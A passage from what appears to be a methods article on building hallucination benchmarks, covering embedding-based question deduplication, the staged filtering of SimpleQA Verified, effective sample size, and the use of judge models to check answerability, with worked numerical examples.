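Results are mixed for names. In SimpleQA, Gemini embeddings caught the Colombian group at a cutoff of 0.77. They missed the questions about transport offices and seven that ask for the season and episode of a *South Park* scene, but TF-IDF caught both groups afterwards. An embedding cutoff can therefore catch some questions built on a template and miss others.

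Other systems have had trouble with names too. *KGCache* (2026) describes a program that looks up facts for a question and reuses them when a similar question arrives. On one of its two datasets, matched questions involved only some of the same people, places and things, on average, at every similarity cutoff that produced matches. The researchers set a stricter cutoff for that dataset, 0.95 instead of 0.90. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) attributes such errors to general embedding models being trained to recognize whether texts are related, not whether they refer to the same thing. Records of two different businesses can therefore score highly because they share a location.

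Embeddings seem to capture numbers even less well. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With four-digit integers, the way years are written, the average was 50%. These results apply only indirectly to deduplication, because the task requires comparing quantities, not just noticing that they differ, and the tests left out dates. But they suggest that a benchmark builder shouldn't rely on embeddings to separate a question about 1917 from one about 1971.

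A filter based on embedding similarity can treat a sentence and its negation as duplicates. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a near-equivalent headline. The embedding model gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the negation a similarity score of 0.94 and the near-equivalent 0.82. A filter with a cutoff of 0.9 would delete the negation as a duplicate and keep the near-equivalent.

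In a larger collection, Cao grouped sentence pairs by how similar people had rated them, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 51.57% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, averaged over the models, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner. This happened even in about 23% of pairs rated above 0.8.

The effect of negation depends on the embedding model's training data. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) compared 60 models in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* and found that models trained only on question–answer pairs barely responded to negation. Most models trained on paraphrase data, which included contradictory sentences, responded strongly. Chiang and colleagues excluded questions from the test because they considered a question and its negation to be the same question. That is true of "Did the keeper leave?" and "Didn't the keeper leave?",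 but not of "Which countries signed the treaty?" and "Which countries did not sign the treaty?"

### From scores to deletions

The basic procedure is to embed every question, compute the similarity of every pair, mark the pairs above a cutoff, and decide which questions to delete. The last step is less obvious than it looks, because similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose that three questions have these invented scores and the cutoff is 0.9:

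- A: "In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse open?"
- B: "In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse open, and how long did construction take?"
- C: "How long did the construction of Skarrow Lighthouse take?"

| Pair | Similarity | Above 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.92 | Yes |
| B and C | 0.92 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.80 | No |

Greedy removal goes through the questions in order and keeps each one unless it is too similar to a question already kept. Given questions A, B and C in that order, it keeps A, deletes B because its similarity to A is 0.92, and keeps C because its similarity to A is only 0.80. If B comes first, it keeps B and deletes A and C because both are too similar to B. A builder should therefore put the preferred questions first.

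*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, removes near-duplicates greedily at a similarity threshold of 0.85, in a fixed order that favors earlier selections. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, try to prevent repeats during generation. The prompt for each textbook chapter includes all the questions already accepted from that chapter and an instruction to avoid near-duplicates. Once the chapter is finished, an embedding filter removes any remaining near-duplicates above a preset similarity cutoff.

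Clustering first sorts all the questions into groups, and the builder then keeps one question from each group. In YourBench, Shashidhar and colleagues use the DBSCAN algorithm with a similarity cutoff of 0.9. Two questions are neighbors if their similarity is above the cutoff. DBSCAN also needs a minimum number of neighbors, and a question with at least that many, usually counting itself, is a core point. Neighboring core points join the same cluster, along with their other neighbors. Questions that belong to no cluster count as noise, and YourBench keeps them.

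With a minimum of 2, A, B and C are all core points and form one cluster. With a minimum of 3, only B is a core point, but A and C join its cluster as neighbors. In both cases the builder keeps one of the three questions. If the builder keeps the medoid, the question most similar to the rest of its cluster, that will be B, which has two parts and is awkward to grade. With a minimum of 4, none of the three is a core point, so all of them count as noise and the builder keeps them all. With a high minimum, the builder would keep even two identical questions. Shashidhar and colleagues don't state the minimum they used, but for deduplication it should be 2.

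Long chains can join questions that have little in common. At a cutoff of 0.9, each link can span an angle of about 26 degrees, so two links can join questions with a similarity as low as 0.62, and three links can join questions with a similarity as low as 0.22. *EmbGen* (2026) merges names in chains like this, using a cutoff of 0.85 on short runs of letters, and describes that cutoff as an implementation choice, not the result of tuning. Chaining makes sense for spelling variants of a single name, but greedy removal seems safer for questions because it deletes a question only if it is itself too similar to one that stays.

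### SimpleQA Verified, stage by stage

Haas and colleagues published the number of questions left after every stage of their work on SimpleQA, together with Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each point. The score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two percentages a and b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is accuracy and b is the share of attempted answers that are correct. On the final set, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a = 55.3% and b = 55.9%, for an F1 of 55.6.

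| Stage | Questions removed | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Embedding similarity, cutoff 0.77 | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| TF-IDF similarity, cutoff 0.4 | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Publishers' choices about AI use | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance of answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0 |
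| Conflicting sources, answers other than numbers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Conflicting sources, numerical answers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Acceptable ranges for numerical answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Selection of difficult questions | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three filters target repetition and account for half of all removals. The one-question-per-page rule removed the most, but it missed most of the Colombian group, presumably because each municipality had its own page. Haas and colleagues list that group under the embedding filter, where it could account for up to 118 of the 224 removals. They reviewed by hand every question pair that scored above 0.4 on TF-IDF. They say a threshold of 0.77 "works well" for the embeddings but report no results for other thresholds.

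When several questions shared a page, the first stage kept one at random from those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. If there were none, it kept any question from the page at random. The description of the later filters refers back to this rule but words it differently. There, the final stage discards questions that all leading models answer correctly. A question that only one model missed would pass the final stage, but the first stage would drop it if all three models had missed another question on the same page.

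In their largest cut after the first, Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because the source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages. They then reduced the number of questions in overrepresented categories, such as questions that ask for a date, which made up 32.8% of SimpleQA.

To find doubtful gold answers, they compared the original sources with the answers of several models that had access to search. They corrected some answers and removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources disagreed. They removed a numerical question if any source differed from the gold answer by more than 5%, then added acceptable ranges to many of the remaining numerical answers. For example, the gold answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, and the new range is 8,199 to 8,365. Adding ranges removed no questions but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points,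 or about 20 answers.

The final selection lowered the score from 58.4 to 55.6, close to its starting value. Some other models' scores changed more. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the finished set than on SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 lower, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 lower, while o4-mini scored 2.9 higher. At least part of GPT-4o's drop occurred because the questions were selected partly based on its mistakes.

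### Why repeats matter when the average stays put

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.3 before the two similarity filters removed 431 questions and 54.4 afterward. An average changes little when the removed questions are about as hard as the rest, so the similar scores don't show that the repeats did no harm. The preference for hard questions may also have hidden a small rise in the score.

Repeats can still distort comparisons between models. The Colombian questions make up 2.75% of SimpleQA, so a model that had learned all the founding dates from a single list would score 2.75 points higher than an otherwise equal model that knew none. That difference is larger than the 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and o3 on the finished set.

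They also make a score less certain than the number of questions suggests. If n questions fall into groups of m alike questions each, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Rho (ρ) is the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if getting one question right doesn't change a model's chance of getting the others right, and 1 if a model always gets the whole group right or the whole group wrong. For one group of 119 questions, n and m are both 119. Nobody has published ρ for this group, but if we assume 0.5, the effective size is 119 / (1 + 118 × 0.5) = 119/60, or about two. Adding more questions of this kind wouldn't help, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ were 0.1, the group would count as about nine questions.

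One such group can make the whole benchmark's score less precise. If SimpleQA's other 4,207 questions are all independent, each contributes one unit of variance to the total number of correct answers, while the group contributes 119 × 60 = 7,140 units. The effective size of the full set is then 4,326² / (4,207 + 7,140), or about 1,650. Keeping only one of the 119 would raise it to 4,208. Under these assumptions, at an accuracy of 50%, deleting the other 118 would reduce the standard error, a measure of the score's random variation, from about 1.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

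The same calculation with a ρ of 0.1 gives an effective size of about 3,270, so the loss depends heavily on ρ, which is unknown. A builder can estimate it by checking how strongly models' results agree within groups. These calculations also treat the questions as a sample of a wider range of facts. Repetition wouldn't matter to someone who wanted to know only how a model does on these 4,326 questions.

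### Weighting a question by the size of its cluster

YourBench keeps one question from each cluster and weights it in proportion to the cluster's size. If 20 candidates ask about the lighthouse's opening year, the one kept counts 20 times as much as a question that resembles no other. Shashidhar and colleagues want frequently asked concepts to count for more and the smaller set to give approximately the same result as the full one.

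Weighting each remaining question by the number of near-duplicates it replaces has some merit, because a fact that several generators independently ask about is probably central to the document. It also saves money, since each model answers one question instead of 20 and its score should change little.

But a cluster's size also depends on how many generators the builder ran, how often a passage appeared in their prompts, and the cutoff. A sentence that occurs in two overlapping passages can produce twice as many questions without being twice as important. Questions about prominent facts are also probably easier to answer from memory, so weighting by cluster size may favor questions that models can already answer.

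The weights also bring back the loss of precision. If the questions are otherwise independent, the effective size of a weighted set is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. A set of 81 questions, one with a weight of 20 and 80 with a weight of 1, has an effective size of 100² / (400 + 80), or about 21, compared with 81 if the weights were equal. In SimpleQA, a weight of 119 on the surviving Colombian question would restore the whole group's influence on the score, but the group's contribution would then depend entirely on whether a model knows when Tipacoque was created.

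Equal weights therefore seem the better default for a hallucination benchmark. A builder who wants to favor central facts could weight each question by the square root of its cluster size. In the example with 81 questions, this gives an effective size of about 71.

### Setting a cutoff

Published similarity cutoffs differ widely. For example, SimpleQA Verified used 0.77, while YourBench and the English half of ANAH used 0.9. These cutoffs are hard to compare because each embedding model distributes its scores differently.

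Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026) measured this difference in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, a study of semantic caches. These caches reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, so they need a similarity cutoff, as a duplicate filter does. Randomly chosen pairs of questions had an average similarity of about 0 with the embedding model MiniLM, and between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base, depending on the dataset. A cutoff of 0.55 is selective with MiniLM, but with gte-base it matched essentially every question to another.

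A cutoff that looks extreme can be ordinary for the embedding model used. *SAND-Math* (2025) reports that a cutoff of 0.99 removed 7.3% of a set of mathematics questions, using the small embedding model potion-base-8M. Haas and colleagues used a different model, and a cutoff of 0.77 removed 7.2% of their questions. The datasets also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model, but it shows that a cutoff is hard to interpret by itself.

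Matching quantiles is one way to adapt a similarity cutoff to a new embedding model. Kulkarni and colleagues noted that the MiniLM cutoff of 0.55 was about the median similarity between a question and its nearest neighbor. With gte-base, that median was 0.85, so they used it as the new cutoff. This keeps the filter about as strict as before, but it also carries over any error in the original cutoff.

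Their MiniLM similarity cutoff of 0.55 was far too lenient for finding true duplicates. They had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether a complete, correct answer to one question would also answer the other. Only 2.1% to 3.9% of the sampled MiniLM matches from chatbot logs and the question site Quora passed. A small model's judgments are rough, but it would have to misjudge nearly all the matches for 0.55 to be a good cutoff.

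A better method starts from labeled pairs. The builder draws pairs from the candidate questions across a range of similarity scores, and people mark which ones are repeats. For each possible cutoff, the builder then calculates precision, the share of flagged pairs that really are repeats, and recall, the share of repeats that the filter flags. Suppose that people find 40 repeats among 100 labeled pairs:

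| Cutoff | Pairs flagged | Repeats among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 50 | 38 | 76% | 95% | 84% |
| 0.90 | 36 | 34 | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 50% | 67% |

Here F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is highest at a cutoff of 0.90. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) describes choosing a cutoff of 0.80 by maximizing F1 on labeled question pairs. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a benchmark builder. With thousands of spare candidates, losing a few distinct questions does little harm, so a lower cutoff with higher recall can be better.

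The labeled pairs also need to resemble the pairs that the filter will compare. *TweakLLM* (2025) reports a precision of about 0.9 at a cutoff of 0.70 on a collection of Quora question pairs, with higher cutoffs adding little precision and losing much recall. Many of the ready-made pairs in that collection are true repeats, but a duplicate filter compares every question with every other, and almost none of those pairs are repeats. The 3,095 questions that Haas and colleagues had after their first stage form about 4.8 million pairs. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of them would produce about 4,800 false matches, which could easily outnumber the real ones.

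A builder choosing an embedding model should check how well it ranks labeled pairs and also measure its precision on matches from the full set, at the cutoff the filter will actually use. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 74,265 pairs, of which 45% were true matches. They scored each system on how well it ranked the pairs and on how precise its matches were at different cutoffs when it searched the whole collection. One system that read both questions together scored 0.816 for ranking but only 0.290 for precision across cutoffs. The nine plain embedding models scored 0.620 to 0.833 for ranking and 0.354 to 0.445 for precision.

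Another option is to use the cutoff only to select candidate pairs and have a person or a judge model decide which are duplicates. Haas and colleagues could use a lenient TF-IDF cutoff of 0.4 because they reviewed the matches by hand. To check its questions against existing test sets, *SAND-Math* retrieved the five nearest neighbors of each question, regardless of score, and had Llama 3.3 70B decide which were true duplicates. The model found only four questions to remove. Some review is worthwhile even after a strict automatic filter. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a manual check after deduplication cut the set from 368 real user queries to 322 by removing mislabeled non-English examples and near-duplicates that the 0.85 cutoff had missed.

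## Deciding whether the reference answers the question

A question set with no duplicates can still contain questions that the reference document doesn't answer. The gold answer to such a question is either a guess or drawn from the generator's training data, so a grader who relies on it may mark a correct reply wrong.

Generators write many questions for which the source document doesn't clearly support the recorded answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned news articles into forecasting questions about the events they reported. DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 745,000 candidates from 248,000 articles, and a second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected 60% of them. The most common fault was that the article didn't clearly establish that the recorded answer was correct.

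### A complete answer from the document alone

A question is answerable if the reference document entails exactly one complete answer to it. "Entails" means that the answer must be true if everything in the document is true. The reader may use arithmetic and the ordinary meanings of words, but no other facts. For example, the passage about Skarrow Lighthouse gives the dates of the storm and the opening, so it entails the number of years between them. "Complete" means that the document covers every part of the question. "Exactly one" excludes questions to which the document supports two conflicting answers, but two wordings of the same answer count as one.

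It is easy to confuse answerability with other properties of a question. These examples all concern the Skarrow passage:

| Question | Does the passage answer it? | Why it could mislead a builder |
|---|---|---|
| How much did Skarrow Lighthouse cost to build? | No | The answer may exist elsewhere, for example in the harbor board's accounts |
| What kind of rock is basalt? | No | Most models can answer from memory (igneous) |
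| What fuel did the lamp burn before 1958? | Yes, kerosene | The question isn't self-contained, because it doesn't identify the lamp |
| Why did Ida Morrell choose granite for Skarrow Lighthouse? | No | The premise is false, because she chose basalt |
| Who designed Skarrow Lighthouse, and how much did it cost? | Only the first half | A judge may find the designer's name and accept the whole question |

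A builder should reject the question about cost even if someone could find the figure elsewhere, because the gold answer can't be checked against the passage. The question about basalt is harmless in itself, but it shows that a judge model that can answer a question from its training data may wrongly accept it when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

The best reply to the granite question is a correction. Bang and colleagues count such replies as attempts, so a model that corrected a false premise in their test would probably lose a point. A document may also not show whether a premise is true. The question "Which prize did Morrell win for the tower?" assumes that she won one, but the passage doesn't mention prizes.

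A judge needs more than two possible verdicts for questions with two parts. *MARA* (2026) describes a system that looks up passages before answering a question and uses a model to label the passages "sufficient", "partially sufficient" or "insufficient". "Partially sufficient" fits the question about the designer and the cost, and it lets the builder keep the answerable half, "Who designed Skarrow Lighthouse?", instead of discarding the whole question.

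### Self-contained wording

To check that a question is self-contained, a builder should show the judge only the question. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark about computer architecture, runs this kind of check on its multiple-choice questions. A model acting as an expert sees only the question and its options, and replies whether it would need more context to answer correctly. A separate prompt asks whether exactly one option is correct. The model must justify each reply in a short sentence, and people verify the questions that pass.

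The first prompt could remove hard questions from the set, because a model might report that it needs more context when the question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer. It would be safer to ask the model whether a reader with a good library could tell exactly which person, place or thing the question is about.

Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, also keep the two properties apart. Their benchmark tests search systems on financial, legal and patent documents, and each question combines one to four facts. The judge, GPT-5 Nano, checks five criteria:

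- The question doesn't refer to the document or its layout.
- It doesn't give away the answer or an intermediate step.
- It requires all of the chosen facts and no others.
- Its wording is clear.
- The chosen facts are enough for a single clear answer.

A question that fails any of the five is out.

Adding context to make a question self-contained can reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues attach a short background note to every question. More than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the exact answer, although the prompt prohibited it. A model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a program removed the rest by searching for the answer's exact words.

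### Four tests of answerability

The easiest test is to give a judge the question and the document and ask whether the document answers the question, as in ANAH. *Sufficient Context* (2024) tried this on 115 labeled examples and found Gemini 1.5 Pro accurate. Searching the text for the gold answer is much cruder but also worked surprisingly well. It fails when the right words appear for another reason. If a generator wrote "In what year did Ida Morrell die?" and recorded 1958 as the answer, the search would find 1958 in the Skarrow passage, where it is the year of the electric lamp.

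The judge's instructions need to match the definition. In *ELOQ*, Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) have their judge look for people, places, organizations or other things that the question mentions but the document doesn't. The question about Skarrow's cost mentions only the lighthouse, so a judge that followed these instructions literally would find nothing wrong with it.

Even a correct "yes" doesn't establish that the gold answer is right. To check the gold answer, a builder can have a model answer the question from the document and compare its answer with the gold one. When Chandak and colleagues did this with their finished training set, Qwen3-32B gave the gold answer 95% of the time. The other 5% may include mistakes by Qwen or the grader as well as bad questions. Some matches may also be misleading, because a model can answer correctly from memory. Running the model again without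 the document, as in OenoBench, helps identify these cases.

Another option is to check quoted evidence, as YourBench does with its citation score. For *GRACE*, a set of 1,915 questions about Canadian federal law, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) sorted quotations into tiers instead. The top tier is for exact copies. Lower tiers allow differences in spacing and formatting, then in quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation. A further tier, "assembled", is for quotations made of separate fragments, each copied exactly. Xu and colleagues added it because their answering model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the one subparagraph that applied. They removed every question with a quotation that fell below this tier.

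Quotations assembled from separate fragments suit statutes but could mislead elsewhere. For example, "The lamp burned kerosene until" and "1986" both appear word for word in the Skarrow passage, but joining them produces a false statement, because the lamp burned kerosene only until 1958.

Quotations are still useful for detecting when a model answers from memory. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on their questions and had it answer new questions with and without the statute. They could trace 80.2% of its quotations to the statute when the model had the text, and 16.8% when it didn't.

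A genuine quotation may also fail to support the answer, so they had GLM-5.2 judge a sample of the questions. GLM-5.2 is from a different model family than the models that wrote the questions and answers. It had to work through the statute before reading the answer's conclusion, and to name a specific defect whenever it gave less than full marks. It also flagged questions that the statute couldn't answer. Questions outside the sample stayed in the set without this check.

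In the most expensive of the four tests, a model with a search tool tries each question several times. Chandak and colleagues used this test on a separate test set of 1,000 questions, which o4-mini-high had written from articles by five news outlets. They kept a question only if Grok 4.1 Fast, with search, answered it correctly in at least three of five tries. This removed 15% of the questions. After further date checks and a manual review, 302 remained.

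A search can expose mistakes in the document, because it brings in other sources. But it doesn't test whether the document contains the answer. A question about Skarrow's cost would pass if the recorded figure matched one the model found online, even if the document didn't give the cost.

The search test also removes questions that are sound but hard to research. Suppose that the document fully answers a question, but the model finds the answer in only 30% of its tries because few other pages mention it. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least three successes in five is:

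10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The filter would discard this question 84% of the time, although nothing is wrong with it. It would keep a question with a 70% success rate 84% of the time and one with a 90% success rate 99% of the time. The 15% of questions that Chandak and colleagues lost may therefore include hard ones as well as unanswerable ones.

That is a serious drawback for a hallucination benchmark, because some models hallucinate most on obscure facts. It is better to use the search test to pick out questions for review. A question stays if a person can find its answer in the document.

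### PreciseWikiQA's two steps

PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer test in HalluLens, has a model judge whether a question is answerable and answer it in a single step. Bang and colleagues choose a section of a Wikipedia page at random and have Llama 3.1 70B write one question about it. The prompt requires a question that the section fully answers, that needs no additional information, and that has only one answer, a word or a phrase. In a separate call, the model receives the question and the section and returns either the answer or the word "unanswerable". If it returns "unanswerable", Llama writes another question. Bang and colleagues also discard any question whose answer is longer than ten words.

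Generating the question and answer in separate calls seems sensible. A model that writes both at once can base the question on a claim that the section doesn't support, then repeat the claim as the answer. In a separate call, the model has to find the answer in the text again. The ten-word limit on answers makes grading easier, but it doesn't test whether the section answers the question, since a wrong date can also fit within the limit.

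Bang and colleagues report that human annotators checked a subset of the gold answers and found 97.2% correct. Their appendix gives the size of the subset as 250 question–answer pairs, so 243 were correct. It also lists two partially correct answers and "0.02%" that the annotators could not verify. The last figure is probably meant to be the fraction 0.02, or five answers, since 0.02% of 250 is less than one answer and five brings the total to 250.

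The 95% confidence interval for a sample of this size is about 94.3% to 98.6%, so a full set of 5,000 questions could contain about 70 to 280 faulty gold answers. The annotators relied only on the reference text, so they wouldn't have noticed a conflicting answer elsewhere on the same page. Their ratings of the answers also don't show whether a reader without the section would understand the questions.

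### What each of DR Pixel's filters removed

Few builders publish the effect of each filter. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DR PIXEL*, did so for a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, which models answer by searching more than a million page images. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote each question from a paper's abstract and some facts from the full text, then located the evidence and wrote a short answer. The questions went through 14 filters. In this table, the last column gives the share of the questions reaching each filter that it removed, calculated from the published percentages:

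| Filter | What a question needs in order to pass | Remaining | Removed by this filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coined names | No product or benchmark name invented by the paper | 99.07% | 0.9% |
| Self-contained reference | No dangling phrase such as "this method" | 97.17% | 1.9% |
| Internal codes | No labels that have meaning only inside the paper | 96.95% | 0.2% |
| Single focus | Exactly one answer | 86.15% | 11.1% |
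| Answer shape | An answer of the right type, such as a winner for a comparison | 85.43% | 0.8% |
| Link to the abstract | A curious reader of the abstract might plausibly ask it | 26.79% | 68.6% |
| Phrasing | Natural wording, after repair if necessary | 24.79% | 7.5% |
| Evidence sufficiency | A model with the evidence answers correctly | 22.06% | 11.0% |
| Relevance | The answer still addresses the reader's original concern | 21.90% | 0.7% |
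| Not memorized | A model without tools fails | 14.91% | 31.9% |
| Not guessable | General expectations, such as "the new method wins", don't give the answer | 3.35% | 77.5% |
| Not easy to find online | A model with four web calls fails | 3.35% | 0.0% |
| Figure or table needed | A model that searches only the text fails | 2.82% | 15.8% |
| Text sufficient | For questions based on text, the same model succeeds | 2.33% | 17.4% |

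Dangling references were rare, but about one question in nine asked for more than one answer. For example, "How does it do on ImageNet, and on COCO?" asks for results on two image collections. The evidence filter also removed about one in nine of the questions that reached it. The figure in the "Remaining" column falls by less than three points at that step only because earlier filters had already removed three-quarters of the questions.

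Human reviewers then read 1,036 surviving questions. They rejected 536 (51.7%), edited 393, and accepted 107 unchanged. They rejected questions mainly because the gold answer contradicted the paper, no single page was enough to answer the question, or the answer was too open-ended to grade reliably.

All 1,036 questions had passed the evidence filter, in which a model reached the gold answer from the evidence. The filter may have missed wrong answers because the generator had selected that evidence itself. If the generator picked a misleading excerpt, another model could draw the same wrong conclusion from it, while a reviewer with the whole paper could notice the contradiction. Reviewing took about 10 minutes per question, or roughly 170 hours in total.

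### How judge errors affect the accepted set

Even a fairly accurate judge can leave a noticeable share of unanswerable questions in the set. Suppose 800 of 1,000 candidates are answerable, and the judge accepts 95% of these and 20% of the rest. It accepts 760 answerable questions and 40 unanswerable ones, so 5% of the accepted set is unanswerable. It also discards 40 answerable questions.

The share of accepted questions that are unanswerable depends as much on the generator as on the judge. If 950 of the 1,000 candidates are answerable, the same judge accepts about 903 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones, so 1.1% of the accepted questions are unanswerable. If only 400 are answerable, it accepts 380 answerable questions and 120 unanswerable ones, and the share is 24%. The second case is realistic, because Llama 4 Maverick accepted only 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues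 started with.

This is a problem for pipelines that regenerate a question until one passes, as PreciseWikiQA does. They produce a question for every section, even those with little to ask about. If 40% of the drafts from a sparse section are answerable, the question that passes this judge has a 24% chance of being unanswerable, regardless of how many drafts were rejected before it.

It would be safer to let the generator decline to write a question. In Bang and colleagues' test of long answers, the generator can reply that it has no question. Xu and colleagues let theirs decline a statute if, for example, it is too short or depends on provisions in another text.

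Cho and Lee measured how often a real judge makes mistakes. Eight language-processing researchers reviewed a sample from each of two filters, and the sample for the question filter had 240 questions, half of which the judge had accepted:

| | People found it sound | People found it faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Judge rejected 120 | 59 | 61 |

Cho and Lee emphasize that wrongly accepted items made up only 4.2% of their sample, but that figure covers both filters and includes rejected items in the total. The error rate among accepted questions matters more to users of the benchmark, and it was 10% (12 of 120). These faults could involve any of the five criteria, not just answerability. A later step picks the best surviving version of each question, so the finished set may be cleaner.

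Nearly half of the rejected questions were sound. Cho and Lee consider this an acceptable price, since a faulty question damages the benchmark.

### What a second judge adds

A second judge with the same error rates could review the 800 questions that the first judge accepted from the 1,000 candidates. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it accepts 95% of the 760 answerable questions and 20% of the 40 unanswerable ones. That leaves 722 answerable questions and 8 unanswerable ones, so 1.1% of the remaining questions are unanswerable.

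Two judges may well make the same mistakes. The question "For how many years was Tomas Reed the keeper at Skarrow?" has no answer in the passage, which gives only the year he left, 1986. A careless judge might count from the blizzard of 1963 and get 23 years. If one model makes this mistake, another with similar training probably will too.

*SynthAVE* (2026) measured this tendency with 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping data. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If a judge accepts a share p of some group of questions, and the correlation between the two judges' errors in that group is ρ, the share that both accept is:

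p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For unanswerable questions, p is 0.2. A correlation of 0.34 gives 0.04 + 0.34 × 0.16, or about 0.094, which is 19 of the 200. Applying these correlations to both answerable and unanswerable questions gives the following results:

| Second judge | Answerable questions accepted | Unanswerable questions accepted | Unanswerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 40 | 5.0% |
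| Independent errors | 722 | 8 | 1.1% |
| Another model family (ρ = 0.34) | 735 | 19 | 2.5% |
| Same model family (ρ = 0.53) | 742 | 25 | 3.3% |
| Identical errors (ρ = 1) | 760 | 40 | 5.0% |

The correlations come from a different task, so the middle rows are only illustrative. Those rows still suggest that a second judge is worth adding and should come from another developer, though it will probably help less than in the independent case. PreciseWikiQA uses Llama 3.1 70B both to write questions and to check them, so the check may miss some of the model's misreadings.

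Large panels have the same limitation. The formula for the effective size of a group of similar questions also applies to judges, and *SynthAVE* used it to estimate that its 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) arrived at an effective size of 2.18 for a panel of nine. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

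The quality of the question set also depends on how the builder combines the judges' verdicts. A majority vote of three independent judges, each with the error rates above, would accept 794 answerable and 21 unanswerable questions, so 2.6% of the accepted questions would be unanswerable. Using two independent judges and accepting only the questions both approve would lower that share but lose 72 more answerable questions.

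A majority vote can also be more lenient than one of the models voting. In *IndicIPR-QA* (2026), a question set about Indian intellectual property law, Gemma 3 12B alone flagged more overlong answers than a majority vote of Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Averaging scores can let a question pass despite a low score from one judge. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) describes a filter that uses DeepSeek and Qwen models as judges. It discards a question that fails any of three yes-or-no tests, including one for a correct answer, then requires an average score of at least 8 out of 12. If the average is taken across the two judges, a question that gets a 6 from one can pass with a 10 from the other. That may be acceptable for style, but it is better to require every judge to confirm that the question is answerable.

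### Questions that deliberately have no answer

One objection to these filters is that models also hallucinate on questions that have no answer. People ask such questions without realizing it, and a set of only answerable questions can't measure how a model responds to them.

The objection is sound, but unanswerable questions need a separate, labeled set so that the grader can give credit for declining when that is correct. If they stay in the main set, the usual grades give no credit to a model that declines or points out that the information is missing. Worse, the generator made up the gold answer, so a model can score a point only by making up the same thing.

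Peng and colleagues built a set of this kind from news articles published in 2024. GPT-4o-mini listed the main claims in each article. They then hid a third of the claims at a time and had the model guess them from the others, without the article. After several rounds, the list was full of plausible claims that weren't in the article. The model removed any claims that the article did support, turned the rest into questions, and discarded those that the article answered. One article about football injuries led to a question about how Justin Jefferson's catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to draft him, which the article never discusses.

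The set also contains questions that the articles do answer. People checked the labels on 216 questions of both kinds and agreed with 94.91% of them, or all but 11.

Peng and colleagues then tested how often models recognized that a question had no answer in the article. With a basic instruction to answer from the document, GPT-3.5 did so 13.89% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B did so 70.98% of the time. Another prompt, which told the models to reason step by step and to state explicitly when the document couldn't answer the question, raised these figures to 61.07% and 91.97%. The improvement may therefore come as much from telling the models to say when there is no answer as from the reasoning.

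These questions suit open-book tests, where the model is given the article. In a closed-book test, a question about the Vikings' draft decision may have a correct answer from another source, and a model that gives that answer isn't hallucinating. Closed-book tests therefore need questions that no source can answer.

Bang and colleagues write questions about things that don't exist. They mix parts of real names to invent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and check the new names against databases of real ones. They also use three language models to invent businesses, events and product brands, and search the web to confirm that the names aren't already in use.

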